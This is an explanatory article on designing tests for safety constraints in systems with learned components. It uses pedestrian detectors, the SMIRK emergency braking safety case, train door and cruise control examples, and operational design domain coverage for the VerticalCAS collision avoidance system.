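# Designing Tests for Safety Constraints in Systems Built on Machine Learning

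## Safety constraints, learned components and test design

A safety constraint is a condition that a system's behaviour must meet to prevent a hazard, which is a state of the system in which an accident can happen but need not. Engineers wrote safety constraints long before machine learning. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, includes the examples that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, that the pressure in a deep-water well must stay below a safe level and that a plant must never release toxic substances. The newer difficulty is that a system may depend on a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. A car, for example, may rely on a neural network trained on labelled photographs to determine whether someone is standing in the road. Test design for such systems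 means choosing the inputs most likely to reveal a broken constraint before the system breaks it in use.

Analysts derive a constraint from a hazard, and the hazard from a loss. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of training slides on the same method, starts with a loss (people fall ill or die from toxic chemicals), names the hazard that allows it (an uncontrolled release) and restates the hazard as a constraint (toxic chemicals must not be released). For a car, the loss is an injured pedestrian, the hazard is the car approaching a pedestrian it has not detected, and the constraint is that the car must detect a pedestrian in its path in time to brake.

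### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually report a model's quality as an average, the share of test cases it got right. A detector can average 99% and still miss every child at dusk, if those cases make up no more than 1% of the test set.

Real test data can be that lopsided. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs in which they had labelled people by hand as adults or children. One of their datasets, shot at night in European cities, has 4,165 labelled adults and 68 children. A detector that found every adult and no children would detect 98.4% of the labelled people.

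The actual detectors were less extreme, but they still missed a much larger share of children than adults. On average they missed 37.72% of adults and 63.20% of children at night, and 18.80% and 41.25% by day. Even Cascade RCNN, which missed the fewest adults at night (6.81%), missed 33.80% of the children. The night-time images contain so few children that the exact figures are uncertain. Li and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because children take up less of the picture. The constraint would still apply in that case, because it covers pedestrians of all sizes.

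*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three variants of the more recent YOLOv12, on nearly 195,000 pedestrians, and compared results by posture instead of age. The detectors did worse on people seen from the side, which is typically how a car's camera sees someone crossing the road. They also did worse when something hid a person's hips, knees or ankles than when it hid the upper body.

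Learning algorithms normally minimise the average error over the whole training set. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that this usually lowers error on common cases but raises it on rare ones. Reporting results by subgroup helps only if the subgroups separate the rare cases from the common ones. In one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used, the label "day time" covered dawn and dusk as well as full daylight. If a detector failed only at dusk, its error rate for "day time" would understate how often it failed at dusk.

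### The learned component inside a system

*Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, treats safety as a property of whole systems because a model, such as a pedestrian detector, does harm only when its output moves a machine or leads a person to act.

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop through which a detector's output can lead to harm in an automated car. The sensor, a camera, takes an image of the surroundings. The software prepares the image and passes it to the detector, which returns boxes around the objects it finds. Decision logic combines the boxes with other information and issues a command, such as to steer left or slow down. The actuators (brakes, steering, motor) carry out the command, the scene changes, and the camera takes the next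 image.

Whether an error matters depends on how the rest of the loop responds to it. Sharifi and colleagues describe a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops, causing no harm. On a fast road with a lorry close behind, stopping because of the same error may be dangerous. Timing matters just as much. If the detector finds a pedestrian half a second late, the car travels about 7 metres further at 50 km/h, but only 1.4 metres further at 10 km/h. The delay may well break the constraint at the higher speed, but probably not at the lower one.

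Conversely, a system can crash even when every component meets its requirements. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

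So a tester needs two kinds of test. Tests of the detector alone show where it makes errors. Tests of the whole loop, on a track or in a simulator, cost far more but show which of those errors break the constraint. They also show whether safeguards outside the model work, such as an independent system that brakes for any obstacle. Carnegie Mellon University recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and building the system to stay safe when the model is wrong. The results for children above support this advice.

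### What a test design technique does

Almost any program accepts more inputs than anyone could test. A test design technique is a rule for choosing a few of them, together with a reason to think they represent the rest.

*Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates the problem with an exercise about a function that computes the price of a bus ride from the passenger's age, the date and time, and the length of the ride. Children under 2 ride free, passengers under 18 or over 65 pay half, and everyone else pays $3. Rides on weekdays from 7 to 9 am and from 4 to 7 pm have a $1.50 surcharge. Outside those hours, trips under 5 minutes are free. Even this simple function has about 122 million possible inputs, counting ages from 0 to 100, every minute of one week, and rides of 1 to 120 minutes.

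*Partitioning* divides the range of each input into groups whose members the program should treat alike. Age falls into four groups (under 2, 2 to 17, 18 to 65, over 65), time into three (weekday peak, weekday off-peak, weekend) and ride length into two. Testers call each input a factor, each group a value, and each complete combination of values a cell. This example has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells, so 24 tests replace 122 million. Trusting those tests depends on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that any input in a cell is as good as any other for revealing a failure. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) illustrates this with a car's brakes. If 0 to 5 km/h is one group, tests at 3.1 and 4.9 km/h should give the same result.

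*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests further when there are too many cells to test each one. The tester makes sure that every combination of a few values appears in at least one test, rather than testing every complete combination. For the bus fare, 12 tests are enough to include every pair of values from different factors. Suppose the programmer forgot that short trips are free only outside peak hours. That fault needs only a short trip and a weekday peak to appear, and the 12 tests include that pair. A fault that also needs a particular age group could be missed. The method relies on such faults being uncommon, and there is evidence for this in ordinary software. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which interactions among six or fewer factors were enough to trigger most failures.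 In its tutorial on the method, the research centre SBA Research (2019) warns that timing problems, poorly chosen groups and more complex interactions can still make it fail.

*Boundary-value analysis* tests each limit where the required behaviour changes, along with the values just below and just above it. For the half-price limit at 18, that means passengers aged 17, 18 and 19. If the programmer wrote "18 or under" where the rule is "under 18", the program undercharges only 18-year-olds. A partition test with a 40-year-old would pass and miss the fault. Working through the limits can also expose gaps in the rules. For example, the description above does not specify whether a ride at exactly 9:00 carries the surcharge.

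### What changes when the component is learned

These techniques rest on assumptions so ordinary that few testers of conventional software would think to write them down.

| Assumption | Bus-fare function | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| A specification defines the right output | A paragraph of fare rules | A set of labelled training images |
| Behaviour is repeatable, and similar inputs behave alike | Passengers aged 40 and 41 go through the same rule | A slight rotation or some fog can change the output |
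| Someone can locate a fault and fix it | One wrong line of code | No single line to correct, so the team retrains the model |

The specification is only partly lost. Nobody can write down which pixels make a pedestrian, and the National Academies note that training examples are always an incomplete specification, because no team can collect every possible input. But the constraint on the car can still be stated in plain words, and a person looking at a photograph can usually tell whether it shows a pedestrian. Testers do lose a convenient oracle, the rule or source that decides whether a test passed. The fare rules supply the right answer for any input, whereas somebody has to label a street photograph.

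Chandrasekaran and colleagues list varying results for identical inputs among the standing problems of testing learned systems. The test environment can add more variation. Sharifi and colleagues point out that pedestrians move at random in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, so two runs of one scenario can end differently. The bigger problem for test design is that a system may handle similar inputs differently even when each result is perfectly repeatable. A correct fare for a 40-year-old is good evidence that a 41-year-old's fare will be correct, but detecting one child at dusk is weak evidence that the system will detect the next child, who wears a darker coat. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore restate the uniformity hypothesis in statistical form, so that all inputs in a cell share one probability of failure. A single passing test is then not enough to judge a cell, and the tester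 has to estimate a failure rate.

The third assumption fails most completely. Wiesbrock and Großmann argue that testers cannot directly treat a failed test of a learned system as a bug, since a statistical system will always produce some errors. That is fair for one missed pedestrian among thousands, but not for a detector that misses a third of the children at night, because such a concentration of failures has a cause that the developers can look for, for instance in the training data. They can then retrain the model, but retraining may change its behaviour anywhere, so they need to run the earlier tests again.

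Testers of conventional software often measure thoroughness by counting how many lines of code their tests have executed. This doesn't work for neural networks either. Processing a single photograph can execute almost every line of a network's code but reveal almost nothing, because what the network learned is in its numerical weights. For this reason, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is developing measures of how much of the input space a set of tests covers. The input space here is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work.

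### Three quantities called probability

When test results are expressed as rates, three different numbers are called by the same name. In the following example, a child crosses an unlit road at dusk in front of an automated car, and all the figures are invented.

The detector draws a box around the child and gives it a *confidence score* of 0.62. The designers have set a threshold of 0.5, so the car treats the box as a pedestrian and brakes. A score of 0.62 means that such boxes are right 62% of the time only if the model is calibrated, which means its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

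The people who wrote the constraint require the car to detect the child in time in at least 99.9% of crossings like this one. This *required success rate* is a decision about acceptable risk, so testers can't find it by studying the model.

Crossings like this one make up 1 in 1,000 of the car's encounters with pedestrians. This is their *occurrence probability*, which depends on roads and people and is the same whichever detector the car uses.

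A detector's score means little by itself. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, the share of pedestrians that Cascade R-CNN missed rose from 1.20% to 10.80% on the same images. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 8.14% and another detector, ALFNet, missed 43.94%, so a score of 0.5 evidently meant different things in the two models.

Confusing the other two numbers is more dangerous. Suppose tests show that the detector finds only half of the children at dusk, and 99.9% of all other pedestrians. Wiesbrock and Großmann compute the overall failure rate by multiplying each cell's failure probability by its occurrence probability and adding up the results:

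0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0015

The detector succeeds in 99.85% of encounters overall but falls almost 50 percentage points short of the requirement for children at dusk. Engineers commonly weigh the likelihood of an accident against its severity, so rarity can be a legitimate reason to rank one hazard below another. But somebody has to make that judgement openly and set the required rate to match, whereas relying on an average leaves it unstated. A test set that mirrored real traffic would contain only about ten such crossings in every 10,000 encounters, so testers have to seek out more of them to find out whether the constraint holds for these children.

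## Writing a safety constraint so that it can be tested

The constraint "the car must detect a pedestrian in its path in time to brake" leaves open whether it covers children at dusk, and testers will look for them only if it does. It also leaves open how early counts as "in time" and how many misses are too many. A hazard analysis can identify the situations in which the constraint must hold, but the people responsible for the system have to set the required detection time and the limit on misses.

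### From a hazard to a command

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst draws the system as a control loop, like the automated car's loop from camera to brakes, and then identifies which of the controller's commands could lead to a hazard. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) goes through the steps for software that controls a train door.

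The loss is an injured passenger, and the hazard is the door closing while someone is in the doorway. The software can give three commands: open the door, close it, or stop its movement. The analyst checks each command against four ways in which it can be unsafe:

- the controller does not give the command when safety requires it;
- the controller gives the command when doing so is dangerous;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
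- the command stops too soon or continues too long.

In STPA, giving a command when it is dangerous to do so, such as closing the door on a passenger, is an *unsafe control action*. Reversing it gives the constraint that the software must not close the door while a person or object is in the doorway. The hazard described a state of the whole train, but the unsafe control action specifies a command and the circumstances that make it dangerous, which is most of what a test needs.

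To find the remaining circumstances, the analyst builds a *context table*, a step that Thomas added to STPA. Its columns are the facts the controller needs to act safely. For the train door, these are whether the door is open, whether someone is in the doorway, whether the train is moving and whether it is aligned with the platform. Each has two possible values, so there are 16 contexts. In each context, the analyst decides whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. The table below shows four contexts for the command "close", all with the door open. The first is Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's example, and the others follow the same reasoning.

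| Train | Person in doorway | Is closing hazardous? | Is not closing hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the platform | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopped at the platform | No | No | No |
| Moving | No | No | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows can be used directly as test conditions. The tester sets up the context, runs the software and checks whether it gives the command. In the last row neither choice is safe, so no constraint on the "close" command can help. The designers have to prevent that context from arising, for instance by stopping the train from moving off with a door open.

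### Generating tests for cruise control

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their software ran on Lego robots and had no learned component. The context table had three variables (speed, time gap to the robot ahead and operating mode) with five values each, which makes 125 contexts for every command. The researchers kept 25 per command, enough to include every pair of values. From these they identified 32 unsafe scenarios, 18 of them involving the command to accelerate, and turned each into a constraint. One constraint is that the software must not accelerate the robot when it has already reached its desired speed.

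A diagram of states and transitions described the intended behaviour, and a program generated tests by following paths through it. In one test, a robot travelling at 44 cm/s with a target speed of 45 cm/s receives the command to accelerate, and should reach the target and switch to cruise mode. The smallest test set, which had 24 tests, covered all 32 constraints but only 17 of the diagram's 32 transitions.

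The full coverage of constraints is weaker evidence than it sounds. The program linked a constraint to a transition when enough of their words matched, and the user could set the minimum match as low as 5%. Full coverage shows that every constraint had a test attached, but the results do not include how many faults the tests found.

Reducing the table before judging its rows is also risky. Some unsafe scenarios depend on all three variables at once, and a table with 25 of the 125 contexts contains only a fifth of the three-way combinations. A dangerous context among the other 100 may never become a constraint, and then no test will cover it.

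In *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) had gone further with an earlier cruise control example. They cut 72 contexts for acceleration to 12 by using pairwise coverage, and then to 6 by applying rules about how the system works. One rule was that pressing the off button or the brake pedal cancels cruise control, so they dropped contexts in which the system was off and the driver was braking. But a car that accelerates in that context is plainly dangerous, and the rule assumes that the cancelling function works, which a test should check.

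### When the controller relies on a learned component

The door software can satisfy its constraint only if it has accurate information about whether someone is in the doorway. If a learned detector supplies that information, the constraint becomes two requirements. The controller must not close the door when the detector reports a person, and the detector must report a person who is there. A context table works well for the first requirement. The second must describe the people and conditions the detector has to handle, and allow for some error.

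As of 2023, few researchers had used STPA to produce tests for systems with learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems, and its table lists test cases as a product of only four. Most of the papers ended with a list of safety requirements. All but two analysed only the system in operation, although a system may miss a pedestrian because of how its developers collected data or trained the model.

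Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the stages of development to the control diagram and breaks the neural network down into its layers. The analyst can then write constraints on the developers' work as well as on the car. For example, a team might require that a detector's training data include images of children at dusk, which anyone could check by counting those images. When Qi and colleagues applied the method to an emergency braking system, they mainly compared the diagrams, reasoning that a fuller diagram lets analysts identify more hazards. That reasoning is plausible, but the comparison does not show that the extra constraints catch more failures.

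### Four parts of a testable constraint

A car cannot fail a test of the requirement that it "reliably detects pedestrians", because the developers can explain away its misses without contradicting the requirement. Suppose the car misses 6 people out of 200. The developers could reply that 97% is reliable, or that the six wore dark clothes on a gloomy day, which nobody had in mind. They could also point out that the detector did draw boxes around some of the six, only with low scores, or that the car's radar registered all six as obstacles, which could count as detection.

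Each reply exploits something the wording leaves out. A testable constraint specifies the context in which it applies, the required output, the threshold the output must meet and the required success rate. The following constraint for pedestrian braking is an example, and all its numbers are invented.

| Part | Illustrative braking constraint |
|---|---|
| Context | An upright pedestrian, 1.0 to 2.0 m tall, comes into the car's path at least 30 m ahead. The car is travelling at up to 50 km/h, by day, at dusk or under street lights. |
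| Required output | The detector returns a box around the person with the label "pedestrian". |
| Threshold | The box has a confidence score of at least 0.5 and appears before the distance falls to 25 m. |
| Required success rate | At least 99.9% of such encounters, counted separately for children and adults in each kind of light. |

The 25 m limit follows from the hazard. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 m in the half second that the software and brakes need to respond, and about 14 m more while braking hard on a dry road. The total is about 21 m, which leaves a margin of about 4 m.

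Precise wording also makes omissions visible. This constraint does not cover a toddler 90 cm tall, which is probably a mistake, but a reviewer can spot and correct it. The constraint also excludes someone who steps out 15 m ahead, which is more reasonable because the car cannot stop in that distance even with a perfect detector. That situation needs a separate constraint, perhaps on how soon the car starts braking or how fast it is going when it hits the person.

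The constraint needs to specify what the success rate counts, such as images or encounters with pedestrians, as well as the rate itself. A detector that misses pedestrians in 7% of images may do little harm if the misses are scattered, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. If it instead misses 7 out of 100 pedestrians in every image of them, the system never detects those seven people. The illustrative constraint therefore counts encounters, although it then takes thousands of them to show that a system meets a rate of 99.9%.

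### A real example: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete *safety case* for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead and estimates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second neural network, the anomaly filter, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks and a final test of physical plausibility, the car brakes with full force.

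The team deliberately limited SMIRK's operational design domain to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h. The main constraint is that the car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It covers two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. The team judged missing a pedestrian to be more severe but ghost braking to be harder to correct. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but has no chance to counteract sudden full braking.

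The team derived measurable requirements for the detector from this constraint. They apply when the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away. Independent engineers tested whether the detector met them on 208,884 simulated images, which included three human figures that the developers had kept out of the training data: a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a child.

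| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process at least 10 images per second. It met both requirements easily, and its largest position error was 12.8 cm.

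Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met all its requirements, but for the requirement in the fourth row, that depends on which limit applies. The specification requires that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, while the results table allows failures in up to 3% of sequences. This discrepancy may be a simple slip. The observed failure rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. Under the specification as written, neither version of the system meets all four requirements, because the detector alone produces too many false positives and the filtered version misses too many pedestrians in quick succession.

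The requirement on sequences is also the most demanding of the three detection requirements. If a detector missed a random 7% of images, as the second requirement allows, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain more than one miss.

"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. The team divided correct detections by all images, including the roughly 4% that show no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only about 96%. Within 80 m, the filtered system detected the pedestrian in 98% of the images that show one.

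The limits are only weakly connected to risk. The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS, the guide to safety cases for machine learning that the team followed, and the limits on misses and false positives were inspired by earlier research. The team checked that 93% was workable for SMIRK, but that check does not establish how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable.

### Results for particular groups

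The team also reported separate results for near and distant pedestrians, walkers and runners, men, women, children, and people only partly in view at the edge of the image. Within 80 m, where the requirements applied, the system detected 99.4% of children. This is far higher than the detection rate on the real night-time photographs in Li and colleagues' study, but the conditions were much easier and a single simulated boy represented all children.

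The detector alone missed 165 of the 1,031 people at the edge of the image, or 16%, and with the filter 22% were missed. The detector also made 165 misses in total within 50 m, which suggests that nearly all its close-range misses were people at the edge of the image. Borg and colleagues call the weakness expected, since partly hidden people are a known difficulty for detectors, and record it in a log of erroneous behaviour. Whether it breaks a requirement depends on whether the 7% limit applies to the average or to each group. Another of their requirements, that the detector perform as required in all situations within the ODD, favours applying the limit to each group.

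Every image of a man in this test set shows the same construction worker. Without the filter, the detector missed 54 of about 67,600 images of him, fewer than it missed of the woman. With the filter, the system missed 2,600 images of him and only 87 of her. The filter, which was meant to prevent ghost braking, probably rejected him because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. Both an average over all pedestrians and the label "male" hide this problem.

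### Tracing requirements to the ODD

Developers can write a constraint that goes beyond what their data support. To guard against this, the SMIRK team linked the requirements on the detector to requirements on the data, which they derived from the ODD. They took many of the data requirements from an earlier project but removed the word "sufficient", because nobody can say when a range of examples is sufficient. They instead asked for images of pedestrians at "all distances" from 10 to 100 m and from "all angles", which no finite data set can literally provide. In practice they used steps of 10 m and, for people crossing the road, seven angles from each side. It would have been clearer to write those numbers into the requirement.

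Tracing one property through the documents shows how such links can reveal a gap. The ODD includes pedestrians who stand still or move at up to 15 km/h, and the data requirements repeat that range. The scripts that generated the images used speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s. The fastest of these is 14.4 km/h, close to the limit, but none of the scripted pedestrians stands still. Borg and colleagues note that stationary pedestrians are difficult for some detection systems, and their tests of the whole system did include a few.

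### What the oracle checks at each level

The detector's oracle compares the box the detector drew with the box that exactly encloses the pedestrian. The simulator produces the second box automatically. The SMIRK team counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the boxes was at least half the area they covered together.

This can turn a harmless error into a failure. If the detector's box covers only part of a pedestrian, the overlap may be 0.3, and the test counts a false positive. The car would still brake for a real person, as the main constraint requires. With the anomaly filter on, all the false positives left in the SMIRK tests were of this type, mostly on distant children who filled only a few pixels. The filter had rejected every cube and pyramid that the testers used to provoke ghost braking. The remaining errors were failures of the component, but they broke no constraint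 on the system.

To test the whole car, the testers ran scenarios in which it would hit the pedestrian if it did not brake, and checked whether it started braking. This oracle does not use boxes. They divided the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, into groups that made 2,430 combinations, and selected 25 scenarios intended to include every pair of values. But 25 scenarios cannot include every pair, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30. The published list contains 21 of those 30, and only one of the six figures walks straight towards the car. Another 13 scenarios used objects such as cones and spheres to test for ghost braking, and the team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

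The car braked for the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios, and it never braked for an object. This is encouraging, but the construction worker appeared in only four of the scenarios, too few to reveal a failure that occurs in a small percentage of encounters. Once the filter rejects anything, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection could therefore stop the car from braking for him at all and break the main constraint, even if the filter wrongly rejects very few images.

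In two of the 25 scenarios, the car started braking at once but still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian was only 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. Full braking should have slowed it by several metres per second in the roughly one second before impact, so something other than the detector may have gone wrong. Both scenarios still counted as passes because the constraint required the car to start braking but set no limit on impact speed.

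## Describing objects and conditions as factors with finite values

The illustrative braking constraint mentions a pedestrian's height, a distance, a speed and three kinds of light. A tester could vary each of these, as well as the pedestrian's clothes, the weather, the road surface and the background. Most of these properties vary continuously, so the tester first has to replace the open environment with a finite model. To do this, the tester decides which properties to treat as factors, how to split each factor into values, and which combinations of values cannot occur. Coverage figures include only cells in the model, so a tester cannot use them to detect properties missing from it.

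### A pedestrian model with ten factors

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) presents such a model, built at Bosch, a maker of car components. The model describes one scene from a European crash-safety programme, in which a child crosses the road illegally in front of a car at a junction with traffic lights. The junction stays fixed, while seven factors describe the surroundings and three describe the person.

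| Factor | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 | morning, day, evening, night |
| Haze or fog | 2 | no, yes |
| Street condition | 5 | dry, wet, icy |
| Sky | 3 | clear, cloudy |
| Rain | 2 | no, yes |
| Reflection on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Shadow on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Type of person | 2 | adult, child |
| Pose | 3 | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist |
| Contrast with the background | 2 | low, high |

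Multiplying the number of values for each factor gives 11,520 cells. The researchers then added the rule that a wet or icy street always reflects, which removes the half of the wet and icy cells that have no reflection. Wet and icy are two of the five street conditions, so the rule removes a fifth of the model (2,304 cells) and leaves 9,216.

Gladisch and colleagues offer this rule only as an illustration, and a tester who adopted it would have to define "wet" as wet enough to shine. Some other rules would delete conditions that can occur. For example, a street is still dry when a shower begins, so ruling out rain on a dry street would wrongly remove another 1,152 cells. Testers should delete only impossible cells, even if others are unusual, because an unnecessary cell adds just a test or two, while a wrongly deleted one can leave a failure permanently undetected.

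Each cell is an abstract test that many different images could match. In a cell with a child walking on a dry street by day, the child may be four years old or twelve, and 10 m away or 60 m. The model has no factor for distance, the car's speed or how much of the person is visible. The braking constraint depends on the first two, and nearly all of the SMIRK detector's close-range misses were of people at the edge of the image. To use the model for that constraint, a tester would need to add all three factors. If each had three values, the number of cells would increase 27-fold, from 9,216 to 248,832.

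No single expert is likely to know every factor that matters. At Bosch, specialists in computer vision modelled what affects the image, and specialists in driver assistance modelled the roads. The researchers kept separate tables for roads and lanes and combined them with a software tool. The road table had 272,160 combinations and the lane table had about 6.8 million, which gave 1.8 trillion when combined.

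### Trees, tables and ontologies

Engineers call a table like the one above a Zwicky box. The same information fits into a *classification tree*, in which each factor is a branch and its values are the leaves. To specify a test, the tester picks one leaf from each branch. A tree is clearer than a table when one factor applies only for some values of another. For example, the intensity of rain applies only when it is raining.

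Both notations work best with a fixed list of factors. But a street may contain no pedestrians or five, each with a different height and pose. An *ontology* can handle this because it formally describes the kinds of things that may occur, their properties and the relations between them. Software can check it for contradictions and derive facts that nobody entered.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) develops an ontology for self-driving trains. It represents a track as a list of segments, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and gives each signal a type, a state and a position relative to the track. The modeller can also set the minimum and maximum number of objects of each kind. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. With four classes of length, four of curvature and two directions, each segment would have 32 variants, and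 a track of three segments would have 32,768.

Wiesbrock shows that an ontology of this kind still assigns every situation to exactly one cell, as a classification tree does. The choice of notation therefore has more effect on how easily experts can write and review the model than on which tests it can produce. For a fixed scene like the one at the junction, a table is enough and is the easiest to check. An ontology is worth the extra work when the number of objects varies. Conventional ontologies record only logical relations, so they cannot express that summer is usually warmer than winter. Wiesbrock adds occurrence probabilities to express such tendencies.

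### Reducing a model of two aircraft

Numerical factors are harder to model because they don't come with ready-made values. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed the method in response to European rules that call for complete coverage of the ODD. Its steps are grouping, analyzing dependencies, defining rules, binning and checking coverage.

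They demonstrated the method on VerticalCAS, an open-source collision avoidance system that Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, modelled on an early version of a real one. VerticalCAS is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet (30 m) vertically and 500 feet (150 m) horizontally. Once a second, it issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Small neural networks, totalling 103 kilobytes, choose the advisory. They replace a 1.22-gigabyte lookup table and agree with it 94.9% of the time.

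The DLR team described an encounter with five factors. The "intruder" is the other aircraft.

| Factor | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 |

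These make 55,296,000 cells.

**Grouping** merges factors that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Merging can hide an important distinction, so Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting the merged factor again to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears. They skipped this step because they had only five factors.

Dependency analysis distinguishes physical relationships between factors from statistical ones. If physics rules out a combination, the tester can delete it. A statistical relationship shows only that a combination is rare. Few children cross the road at night, for example, but the car still has to brake for those who do.

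**Defining rules** turns the physical relationships into limits on the model. The first rule is based on how quickly the vertical gap between the aircraft can close. If the intruder flies level, the gap closes no faster than the maximum vertical rate of the aircraft that carries the system, 3,200 feet per minute or about 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can shrink by at most 53.3τ feet. A near collision at the closest approach requires a gap of less than 100 feet, so the largest gap that can still lead to one, in feet, is:

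h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so the rule drops an intruder 700 feet above. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range remains relevant. A second rule drops encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, because the aircraft with the system is either below the intruder and descending or above it and climbing.

**Binning** divides each numerical factor into ranges. The team used steps of 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second. They also fixed the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory at one value each, which reduced the model to 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells. The two rules cut this to 76,416.

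**Checking coverage** means comparing the remaining cells with existing test data. A cell is covered if at least one data point falls into it. The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 6,455 of the original 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after the rules were applied (2.62%). The rules had therefore removed more than two thirds of the cells that the earlier simulations covered.

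The check also lists the 74,415 cells without data. Testers can turn each one into a new scenario, run it and repeat the check until no empty cells are left. This list is probably the method's most useful product, because the 1.97 million rows alone don't show how much is missing. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not show whether the system behaved correctly in any cell.

### Dangerous encounters that the reduction removes

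Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This claim is nearly justified for the altitude limit when the intruder flies level, because the limit allows for the fastest possible approach. It is not justified for the rule about diverging aircraft, which accounts for most of the reduction. That rule alone removes 96,000 of the 192,000 cells, while the altitude limit alone would remove 39,168.

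Suppose an aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 150 feet per minute, with 10 seconds to go. The two are moving apart vertically, so the rule excludes the encounter. But the aircraft descends only 25 feet in that time, and a vertical gap of 75 feet is a near collision if the aircraft are also close horizontally.

The system's own advice can also turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one. Suppose an aircraft is 400 feet below the intruder and descending at 600 feet per minute, with 20 seconds left. If it continues, the gap will grow to 600 feet. If a faulty network advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot complies at the average acceleration in Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the aircraft will end up about 50 feet above the intruder. The altitude limit keeps this encounter because the aircraft could climb, but the diverging rule removes it because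 the aircraft is currently descending. The test must determine whether the network would give such advice, so a rule for choosing tests cannot assume the answer.

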